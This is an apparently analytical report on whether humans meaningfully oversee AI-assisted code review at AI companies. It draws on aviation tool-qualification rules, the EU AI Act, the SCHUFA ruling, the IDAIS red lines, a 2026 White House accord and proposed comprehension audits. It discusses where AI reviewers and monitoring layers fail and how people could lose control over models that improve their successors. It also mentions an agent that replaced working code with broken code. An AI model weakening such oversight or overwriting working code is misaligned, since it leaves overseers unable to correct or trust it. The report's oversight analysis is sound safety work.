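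In the most detailed test of remedies, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's estimate of its own confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

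Here people clearly improved on the AI, but they saw only the cases it was unsure about. By these figures, the AI made about 236 errors, about 111 of them in the 280 sentences that went to people. The AI was more confident about the other 125 or so, and nobody would have reviewed them. A company that escalates only the changes an AI is unsure about could have the same problem, so it would also need people to check a random sample of the others.

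The researchers then tried nine forms of AI help on the sentences with low confidence. Showing people the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict, worked best. When the AI's verdict was right, this raised accuracy from 71% to 79%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64% with the evidence and 62% without it, so the help did no measurable harm.

When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to about 85% if the AI was right, but fell significantly below that of unaided people if it was wrong. Neither displaying the AI's confidence nor repeatedly warning people that it could be mistaken solved the problem. Showing people two opposing arguments avoided the harm but gave no benefit when the AI was right.

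When several people voted on each sentence using only the evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. By a later round, people had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. A company would therefore have to keep testing whether its AI assistance still helps reviewers, especially since people who rely on AI for years may lose skill instead of gaining it.

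In code review, showing only the evidence would mean giving an engineer a failing input or the relevant lines from another file without the AI's verdict on the change. Nobody has shown that this would work as well as it did for fact-checking. A person checking a fact has a short sentence to read and knows what claim to check, while a large code change may contain a fault that none of the evidence concerns.

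A simpler measure is to label code as AI-written. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, tested such a label on human-written Python files with planted faults. Some reviewers saw parts of the code labelled as AI-generated, and others saw the same parts without the label. The label made reviewers take longer but not look more closely.

Companies could also mix known faults into ordinary reviews to keep engineers alert. McAleese and colleagues and Tufano and colleagues both planted faults, but they did so to measure how many of the faults people found, not to test whether the practice makes people more careful. It would at least show engineers how often they approve faulty work. In the CriticGPT study, the planted faults were on average more severe and harder for people to spot than the ones ChatGPT had made, and engineers who practise on one kind may not get better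 at finding the other. Companies could avoid some of this problem by reusing real faults that their AI reviewer missed and showing them to engineers along with the reviewer's original approval.

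## Aviation's rules for letting a software tool replace a human check

When an engineer reads less of a change because an AI reviewer found nothing wrong, the engineer lets a tool replace part of a human check. Aircraft makers have faced this choice with ordinary software tools for decades, and aviation has detailed rules for it. Under those rules, the evidence required for a tool depends on which checks people stop doing because of it and how much harm a failure of the aircraft's software could cause.

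### DO-178C, DO-330 and qualification

DO-178C is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. RTCA, an American standards organisation, published it in December 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued an equivalent called ED-12C. A companion document, DO-330, covers the tools that engineers use to write and check the software.

These standards are voluntary. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, accepts DO-178C as one way to show that software meets its safety regulations. A company may propose another way, but if it chooses DO-178C it must follow all the parts that apply, according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) keeps its own guidance, *AMC 20-115D*, as close to the FAA's as it can.

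DO-178C sets objectives, such as showing that the code meets its requirements. The objectives that apply depend on the software's level. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a crash, and levels B, C and D are for progressively less serious failures.

A tool needs "qualification" if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. Qualification is a formal demonstration that engineers can rely on the tool for a stated purpose. The *DO-330 Introduction* from AFuzion, a company that trains aviation engineers, applies the same rule to aircraft electronics. If Google's rewritten circuit were going into an aircraft, AlphaEvolve would not need qualification as long as the designers verified its proposal. If they relied on an equivalence checker to verify it, the checker would need qualification.

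### The three criteria

AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that DO-178C classifies tools by what an error in the tool could do to the software. It has three criteria:

1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error.
2. The tool checks the software and could miss an error, and engineers also use its result to justify dropping or reducing other steps.
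3. The tool could miss an error, but engineers use it to replace only the check it performs.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level, or TQL. TQL-1 is the most demanding and TQL-5 the least.

| Software level | Could insert an error (criterion 1) | Could miss an error, and other steps are dropped (criterion 2) | Could only miss an error (criterion 3) |
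|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At the strict end, the testing approaches what DO-178C demands of Level A software itself, according to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools.

Take a Level A program that moves an aircraft's control surfaces. An analysis tool searches the code for divisions by zero, which could halt the program. The qualification it needs depends on what the engineers do:

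- If they still read all the code for divisions by zero, the tool replaces nothing and needs no qualification.
- If they stop reading for these faults but still run tests that try to cause one, criterion 3 applies and the tool needs TQL-5.
- If they also drop the tests because the tool found nothing, criterion 2 applies and it needs TQL-4.
- If the tool rewrites the code to prevent the fault and nobody reviews the edit, criterion 1 applies and it needs TQL-1.

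The tool is equally good at finding faults in the first three cases, but a fault it misses is more likely to get through when fewer checks remain. Suppose it misses 10% of these faults and the tests would catch 80% of the ones it misses. Then 2% of the faults get through if the engineers keep the tests, and 10% if they drop them.

The previous version of the standard, DO-178B, put all verification tools in one class. Companies that want to claim equivalence with DO-178C for older software now have to requalify some of those tools. The FAA asks for this when a company uses a tool's result to justify dropping other steps on Level A or B software.

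### The evidence a tool needs

*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of research on a tool that searches code for faults, lists what the tool's developers would have to supply before aircraft makers could rely on it without checking its results. They would have to write down what it does and what it doesn't cover, plan how to verify it, and have a process for recording and resolving its own faults. They would also need controls to ensure that engineers use the qualified version.

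An AI company could usefully copy the requirement to state where a tool's coverage ends, so that engineers know what they still have to check. For OpenAI's reviewer, the document would have to describe the findings the tool withholds because they are unlikely to be worth an engineer's time.

### Independence between author and verifier

DO-178C also requires some checks to be independent, which generally means that the person who checks an item did not write it. Sion and April (2026) point out in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that higher software levels require more independence. They also adapt IEEE 1012, a standard that distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence, to AI agents. In their version, an agent that verifies code should not see the author's conversation or reasoning, the author's system should not be able to configure the verifying agent or shut it down, and nobody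 should reward that agent for letting changes through.

Researchers tested part of this idea with three small programs, such as a room-booking service. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each program and its tests. A second copy of Claude, starting fresh, wrote tests from the specification before seeing the code, then added more after reading it. The researchers ran both sets of tests on versions of the programs with 46 planted faults. The first copy's tests caught 85% of the faults on average, and the second copy's caught 95%. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took the second copy's place, its tests caught 85%.

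All the programs Claude wrote were correct, so the difference came from gaps in its tests. Claude had handled some subtle requirements correctly but never tested them, so a later change could have broken them unnoticed. Starting fresh with the same model evidently provides some useful independence. The result for GPT-5.5 is harder to interpret because it may have been worse at this task, and one pair of models can't show whether using another company's model generally helps.

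The tool that ran the experiment's tests also called some of them incorrectly, which accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that had seemed invalid. A release rule based on the second copy's tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, and in 8 of 15 after the researchers fixed the problem. The researchers discovered it because Claude, as the author, had objected to the faulty tests. If the tool had instead counted failures as passes, nobody would have had a reason to object. Aviation's rules cover this kind of supporting software because its errors can go unnoticed in this way.

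### Applying the criteria to an AI code reviewer

Suppose an AI company applied these rules to the change that removes duplicate documents from its training data. If an engineer still reviews all the code and the usual tests still run, the company needs little evidence that the AI reviewer works. If a clean result from the AI reviewer lets the engineer skim the code, the AI has replaced part of the human review and criterion 3 applies. If the company also drops a second reviewer or some of the tests, criterion 2 applies instead.

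A reviewer that edits the code falls under criterion 1 unless someone verifies its edits. Such edits can break working code. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, Codex replaced 13 of Claude's working solutions with broken ones.

Claiming that a person verified the AI's output is much easier than having a person verify it. A company that checks only the comments its AI reviewer makes is relying on unverified output for every change the reviewer doesn't comment on.

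Even an engineer who reads every line may not be doing a full review. In the trial by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started with GPT-4's review concentrated on the lines it had flagged. A company that claims the AI replaces nothing should have evidence that its engineers find as many of the faults the AI missed as they would have found alone.

The company would also have to decide how critical the code is. Aviation classifies software into agreed categories by the harm a failure could do to an aircraft and the people in it. AI training code has no equivalent categories, but a company could still treat a script that draws charts differently from code that determines what its next model learns.

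### Why a language model is hard to qualify

An ordinary verification tool can have a precise requirement, such as "report every line that the tests never ran". A requirement to "find the bugs in this change" is much less precise, because nobody can list in advance every fault it should cover. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes the same difficulty with AI on board aircraft. Certification requires developers to trace each function to a documented requirement and test it, but a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from training data.

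A company could narrow the requirement to one kind of fault and measure how often the model misses it. As with the sample of Anthropic's transcripts, the company would need about 3,000 representative examples with no misses to support a miss rate below one in 1,000. Collecting them might be feasible for changed thresholds in a settings file, but ordinary software could probably find those faults. For faults that need a language model's judgment, it is much harder to know whether the examples are representative.

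A language model may also give different answers when it reviews the same change twice. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, argues that such output doesn't fit a qualification process built around predictable tools. It leaves open whether anyone can estimate the number of false alarms and misses, and concludes that a human must stay in the loop until the standard changes. Variation is probably the easiest of these problems to reduce. A company can keep the model's version and settings fixed, or run it several times and keep every finding. Neither measure makes the review safer if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

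Updates are harder to deal with. *ESBMC* warns that each release that changes what a tool can do may require requalification, a heavy burden for a tool under active development. The FAA expects companies to analyse the impact of changes to a qualified tool or its operating environment. With ordinary software, developers can often show that an edit affects only certain functions, but retraining a language model can alter its behaviour on any input, so the company might have to repeat the whole test. A company that rents the model from a supplier may not control when the model changes.

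Aircraft makers can avoid most of this qualification work by having people or qualified tools verify what the language model proposes. The model could suggest tests for an engineer to read, or a proof for a separate program to check. It could save a lot of time without being qualified itself, because nobody relies on its judgment alone.

### What regulators said in 2025 and 2026

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA wrote that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output (EASA, 2026). If a company relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This applies the existing principle to AI but does not explain how anyone could qualify a language model. EASA also warned, about AI in aviation generally, that "simply placing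 a human 'in the loop' is not enough". People need training, clear responsibility and a workable way to override the system.

In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal excludes AI verification tools that lack independent human checks, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a website for drone pilots. If the summary is right, companies could not use the new specifications to justify relying on such a tool, although the exclusion would not itself ban it.

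More specific guidance may follow. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate part of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the agency was moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation. Standards bodies are also working on AI. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) lists a joint European and American aviation standard, planned for the end of 2026, and a draft international safety standard with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

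The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) set an interim policy for the agency's employees and contractors, so it did not settle what aircraft makers may do. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA plans to build on aviation's experience with software and automation. The FAA's 2017 circular has no separate category for AI tools, which suggests that a company following DO-178C would have to ask the same question about unverified output that it asks about any other tool.

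### Whether the rules suit fast-moving software

AI developers could object that these rules were made for products that change slowly and have detailed requirements. An aircraft maker knows what its control software must do before anyone writes it, while researchers often change training code to find out what works. Fully qualifying each new AI reviewer could take longer than the reviewer stays in use.

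This is a good argument against adopting DO-330 unchanged, but DO-178C does not rule out working in short cycles. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) adapts Scrum, which divides work into short cycles, to the standard and keeps the rule that engineers must qualify a tool if they rely on its output without fully verifying it by hand. According to LDRA, another seller of verification tools, DO-330 also allows for use in other industries, such as car making and space.

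The reason for the rule about unverified output also applies at any speed. Suppose an AI reviewer misses one serious fault in every 200 changes and nobody else reads the code. A team that merges 20 changes a week lets through about one such fault every ten weeks, while a team that merges 2,000 lets through about ten a week. The faster team therefore depends more on its reviewer, even though it has less time to gather evidence about it.

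Qualification exists so that a good tool can take over from people, but aviation may require more proof of tools than of people. Engineers do not normally have to demonstrate their miss rate before they review Level A code. If an AI reviewer misses 10% of faults and tired engineers miss 30%, insisting on the engineers could make the software less safe. AdaCore makes the related point that automated tools are potentially more reliable than humans at some work. Still, a company that has not measured both miss rates has no basis for deciding that a tool should replace its engineers.

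## Laws and proposals that require a human decision

No law in force in the European Union or the United States appears to require a person to review changes to an AI system during development, with or without an AI's help. Aviation regulators expect evidence about a software tool before people stop checking its output, but AI companies face no such rule for the models that review their code.

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws, but it largely exempts development. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, points to Article 2(8), under which the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Lawmakers did not want to undermine research, according to Recital 25, one of the Act's explanatory notes.

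Apollo argues that this exclusion ends once a company deploys a system, even if only its own staff use it. If so, an AI reviewer that engineers rely on every day might fall under the Act. But the Act also exempts systems made and used solely for scientific research. It requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems, and its list of high-risk uses does not include code review.

American federal policy on AI is mostly voluntary. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that a June 2026 order lets companies give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before release and rules out any licensing scheme. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally. A company could probably comply with both even if no human read the changes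 to its training code.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended text, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". The rule therefore governs finished systems and can serve only as an analogy for reviewing design changes.

It doesn't apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that lawmakers moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. For AI built into products that already have their own safety legislation, the date is 2 August 2028. According to the amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the postponement is due to late technical standards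 and delays in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance.

Article 14 lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies each one to an engineer who uses an AI code reviewer.

| Under Article 14, the overseer can | An engineer could |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies | Know which kinds of fault the reviewer tends to miss |
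| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Remember that a report of no faults may be wrong |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know that the reviewer may have withheld a doubtful finding |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Reject a change that the reviewer approved |
| Interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure | Suspend automatic approvals |

The engineer who approved the removal of duplicate documents after reading a summary probably had the power to reject the change. But an engineer can't know the AI reviewer's limitations if the company has never measured how many faults the reviewer misses. By this standard, an AI company would have to give its engineers that measurement before asking them to oversee anything.

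The Act requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on AI, which it calls automation bias, but it does not require them to resist it. In a study by Jain and colleagues, people still followed an AI fact-checker's wrong verdicts too often, even after repeated warnings that it could be mistaken. A company could satisfy the Act's wording by putting the same warning on every code review, without improving any decisions.

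The strictest part of Article 14 applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Member states can drop this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. If a similar rule applied to training code, two engineers would each have to check the change itself. GitHub now lets its AI reviewer approve changes, but that approval could not replace either engineer's check.

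Gaube and colleagues, who wrote their framework partly in response to Article 14, distinguish correcting a single output in real time from "systemic" oversight, in which developers study many outputs and then redesign or retrain the system. Retraining is both a design change and a way for people to correct a system already in use. If one AI proposes the new training process and another approves it, people may lose control of that correction.

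### What the EU asks of general-purpose model developers

The AI Act sets separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. These duties are closer to the design process. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risk.

Providers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool. A company that signs the code's safety chapter promises to assess risk throughout a model's life, including during development, and to continue developing, selling or using the model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable.

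The code requires every signatory to consider the risk that people lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, which might happen if the model autonomously creates or improves AI systems. It also lists a low level of human oversight and the ability to automate AI research as things that could make a model dangerous.

Signatories have to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before it goes on the market. Three of the required items bear on AI-assisted review:

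- how the company has used the model, and expects to use it, to develop, oversee or evaluate other models
- how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision
- how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems

So the AI Office should learn that a company uses one model to review another's code. It won't necessarily learn whether an engineer also reads the code, how many faults the reviewing model misses, or how often anyone overrules it. The company could truthfully report that an AI reviews every change and a person approves it, even if that person approves every change without reading it.

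The code's rule for safety tests is a better template for such a report. For each relevant test, companies must supply at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that others can interpret the results for themselves. The code does not seem to require the same for design reviews, but a few randomly chosen approved changes, with the AI's verdict and the engineer's comments, would be more informative than a description of the procedure. Five examples would still be far too few to estimate a miss rate.

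### The credit score that counted as a decision

Courts have had to decide whether a person or a machine really made a decision in cases unrelated to software design. The most important European case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes how a consumer was refused credit on the basis of a SCHUFA score and asked for information about the logic behind it. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions and it only supplied them with information.

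The dispute was about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score was already such a decision, even though another company received the score and chose whether to lend.

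In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on the German court's finding that banks refused loans in almost all cases where the consumer's score was too low. The score therefore counted as the decision even if a bank employee signed the refusal.

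The Court also worried about a gap in protection that would leave consumers unable to get an explanation of their score from anyone. TLT, a British law firm, summarises the argument: if only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so it protects even people who never invoke it.

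Under the ruling, whether SCHUFA has made a decision depends on what its customers do with the score. If one bank refuses everyone below a threshold and another weighs the score against income and savings, the same score could be a decision at the first bank and only advice at the second. This is inconvenient for SCHUFA, which may not know how each bank uses its scores, but it directs attention to practice instead of job titles.

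### Meaningful involvement and token gestures

Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 warn that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight has to be meaningful, not a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the machine's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

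A Dutch appeal court applied this idea to Uber in April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and it argued that employees had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that the employees' role had been much more than symbolic. Britain has since written the idea into its data protection law, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it.

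A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, in a form she could understand, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A business that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the person's interest in an explanation against the business's interest in secrecy.

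The engineer with the one-paragraph summary falls short of the 2018 guidelines. The engineer had the authority to reject the change and, presumably, the competence to judge it, but did not consider all the relevant data, because most of it was in the several hundred edited lines. Since nobody could approve a large change if they had to read everything, a sensible reading of the guidelines is that the reviewer must examine whatever could show that the machine is wrong. In the case of the duplicate documents, that might be a sample of what the program deleted.

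### Applying the SCHUFA test to a code reviewer

Article 22 protects people from decisions about themselves, so it does not apply when an engineer merges a change to training code. The SCHUFA reasoning can still help identify who or what decides. If a team merges nearly everything the AI reviewer approves, the reviewer's verdict is in practice the decision, even if a person's name is on the approval.

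The CJEU relied on what banks did after a low score because refusals harmed consumers. In code review, by contrast, faults get through when the AI mistakenly approves a change, while its objections cause delay. A team that wants to know whether it draws strongly on the AI reviewer should therefore look at what engineers do after the AI approves a change.

Even then, the rate of agreement is only a starting point. Suppose an AI reviewer approves 1,000 changes, of which 20 contain a serious fault, and compare two engineers who each see all of them:

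| | Changes merged | Changes rejected | Faulty changes among those rejected | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | 990 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Engineer B | 990 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

Both engineers follow the AI 99% of the time, so a court that looked only at reliance would treat them alike. Both also have some actual influence on the results, since each overturned ten of the AI's verdicts. But engineer A removed half of the faults the AI had missed, while engineer B might have rejected ten good changes for untidy formatting. The law has had little reason to make this distinction, because the legal test is whether a person took part in the decision. A company that wants oversight also has to find out whether that person's involvement improved the results.

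The argument about a gap in protection applies better to AI-assisted review. In the SCHUFA case, the bank had the power to decide but didn't know how the score worked, while the agency knew but denied making a decision. The same split can occur within one AI company. The engineer who merges a change may not know how the AI reviewer selects which findings to show, and the team that set the reviewer's threshold doesn't approve changes. Each can then blame the other if a fault gets through.

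The CJEU closed the gap by putting duties on the maker of the score as well. An AI company could also make the team that runs the reviewer responsible for measuring what the reviewer misses, explaining what it withholds, and warning engineers after it is updated. A conscientious engineer would then have some information on which to base a decision, though a careless approval would still not be oversight.

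An engineer can check an AI reviewer's findings more easily than a bank can check a credit score. A bank can't easily rerun SCHUFA's calculation or test it on people whose outcomes it already knows. An engineer who runs the code on an input that the reviewer says will fail is drawing strongly on the test result rather than on the reviewer's verdict.

### The IDAIS-Beijing statement

The laws so far deal with human decisions about people or finished products. A proposal from March 2024 is directly about AI that changes AI. Scientists from China and the West met in Beijing that month for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on extreme risks from AI, and published a list of red lines that no AI system should cross. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's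 code of practice.

One of the red lines is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human ...". This covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so it would also apply to a model that designs its successor. The statement is not binding and does not define "approval". The table shows how far the engineer's approval would satisfy increasingly demanding readings of the term.

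| What "approval" might require | Would the engineer's approval count? |
|---|---|
| A person with the right permission accepts the change | Yes |
| The person could also have stopped it | Yes, if the engineer had the time and authority to delay the release |
| The person also understands what the change does and its main risks | Not after reading only the summary |
| The person also has evidence for this that doesn't depend on an AI's word | No, unless the engineer ran a check or read the relevant code |

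The wording supports the least demanding reading surprisingly well. "Explicit" rules out treating silence as approval, as when a system merges a change if nobody objects within a day, but a person can explicitly approve something they don't understand. It is also unclear whether someone must approve each change. A manager who allows an agent to merge its own work for a month has explicitly approved a policy, but not the individual changes. The small team at OpenAI whose coding agent often merged its own changes had, in effect, approved such a policy.

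The purpose of the statement supports a stronger reading. The signatories wanted to prevent AI systems from improving beyond human control, and an approval that would be given to any change does nothing to prevent that. A patient's signature on a form is not valid consent if nobody explained the operation, and it would be strange to require less understanding when the risk is to everyone.

But the more demanding readings do not prohibit help from AI. The statement calls for investment in automated testing of models, with appropriate human oversight, and puts the burden on developers to show that their systems won't cross the red lines. It mentions experiments and mathematical proofs as ways to do this. An engineer who approves a circuit after an equivalence check, having read the specification and the limits on the inputs, could satisfy even the requirement in the last row of the table.

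The word "assistance" may matter more. If an AI must be unable to improve itself without human help, people have to contribute something besides permission. Supplying computers and electricity could count as help, but almost any project does that. A stricter reading requires people to do some of the work, such as choosing the goal, writing the specification or designing the tests.

Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. When Claude leads a task, the human assistance may be little more than a short prompt and some supervision, though the person who writes the prompt still chooses the direction. As AI takes over more of the technical work, a rule that requires real human assistance would prohibit projects that a rule requiring only approval would allow.

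This would be costly, because it would force companies to keep people in jobs that AI might do better. An advocate of the rule could reply that people who still do part of the work are more likely to understand what they approve. Nobody has shown how much of the work they would have to do to understand it.

### The White House accord

The newest American commitment is about how companies supervise their models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, among them Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

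1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The agreement creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts it with the June order, under which the government was to examine new models before release, but only on a voluntary basis.

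Unlike Article 14, the accord covers training, so in principle it applies when companies make design changes. But The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes only passages about monitoring models, especially for risks from hacking and biological and chemical weapons. None of these passages requires a person to approve changes to a model's code or training data.

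They don't address reviewers' use of AI either. A company could have agents run the controls, ask another model to check the agents, and give the internal team a summary. The outside auditor could then use AI to read the company's records and send the board committee a report based on that reading. People would be involved at each layer, but they might all depend on similar models that miss the same problems. The EU's code at least requires its signatories to report that they use a model to oversee other models.

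Outside auditors could make the biggest difference because they can choose their own tests. They could plant faults in proposed changes, count how many reach the main code, and compare the results with and without the human reviewers. Whether any will do so depends on terms that are still open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method.

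The companies have agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those standards could require each company to record which of its checks relied on AI, how many known faults those checks missed, and how often a person overruled them. An auditor could verify all three without deciding what counts as meaningful human involvement.

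## A proposal to test whether researchers still understand the work

An outside auditor can plant faults and count how many get through, but can't tell from the count whether the people who approve changes understand them. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose examining those people. A team that couldn't explain its own work would have to stop releasing anything that depends on it. The proposal follows a demanding reading of the IDAIS red line, because its authors consider approval without comprehension "meaningless".

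Nobody has tried this at an AI company. So far the proposal consists of a detailed design, two invented examples and a plan for a pilot.

### How a comprehension audit works

An audit examines one "contribution", a piece of research that changes the company's products or beliefs. It could be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training process, and it may include many pull requests or the work of hundreds of agents running at once. The people who directed the work and accepted the results answer for all of it, however much of it an AI did. The auditors are technical experts, preferably from outside, who spend months inside the company. They work in five steps:

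1. They choose a contribution. They pick some at random and others because they are important or show warning signs.
2. They study the code, experiments and records without telling the team.
3. They call the responsible people to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, at too short notice for anyone to learn the work from scratch.
4. They ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails, and they follow up on the answers.
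5. They give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and write a report that the team can appeal.

During the meeting, the team may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. The auditors may use AI to prepare, but they have to understand the material well enough to justify the grade themselves.

To pass, the team must thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, and know the findings well. Only one person needs to be able to answer on each important point. The team doesn't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does any better than the rest of the industry can. The auditors want to know what the team understood when it approved the work, so people must say if they learned an answer later.

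A single critical gap results in a failure. Until the team shows the auditors that it has closed the gap, work on the contribution stops and the company cannot release any system that depends on it, even for internal use. After repeated failures, the unit loses its permission to release anything and the company must roll back the affected releases. Lesser gaps result in a conditional pass with a deadline for closing them. The results should not affect anyone's performance review.

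### Two invented audits

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases they produced with Claude's help. In one, a team of five has built a tool that runs training experiments and automatically passes the best model to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, every pull request had a review, and the tests passed. The team lead explains the scoring well and says the tool leaves out runs that stop early. When an auditor asks to see where, a colleague opens the code and finds that it fills in an unfinished run's missing scores with the median of the finished runs. An unfinished run could therefore win. Nobody in the room knows whether one has, and the team fails.

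In the other case, an engineer noticed a six-point swing in a test result, listed three possible causes, ran the test again under different conditions and reported the second result. When questioned, the engineer admits having no good reason for excluding the first result. The team passes because the engineer knew what had happened and could see the weakness in the analysis. The auditors recommend more rigour but treat the mistake as poor judgment, not a lack of understanding.

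A pass therefore doesn't mean that the work is right. This is reasonable, because people would hide their mistakes if admitting them meant failing the test. But the model in the second case can still go ahead with a test result that nobody has justified.

### Whether understanding can work as a gate

The proposal's main claim is that companies need a point at which automation has to stop, and that they can set it by testing whether researchers still understand the work. Regulators already examine nuclear reactor operators, although the principles of reactors are well understood. Testing AI researchers' understanding has the advantage that nobody first has to agree on how capable a model must be to be dangerous.

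Auditors can examine only a small share of the work, and the arithmetic is the same as for a random sample of Anthropic's transcripts. If 10% of contributions would fail, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 45 audits. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 70%, the chance of finding one in 22 audits at the 10% failure rate falls to about 80%.

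Finding one failure also doesn't stop the others. Suppose a company completes 1,000 contributions in three months and 100 of them would fail. The 22 audits would find about two, and the other 98 would go ahead. The audits can therefore alert the company to a problem, but they can't stop most of the failing work unless the company responds to a failure by pausing much more than the contribution that failed. The prospect of an audit might make people more careful, though. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

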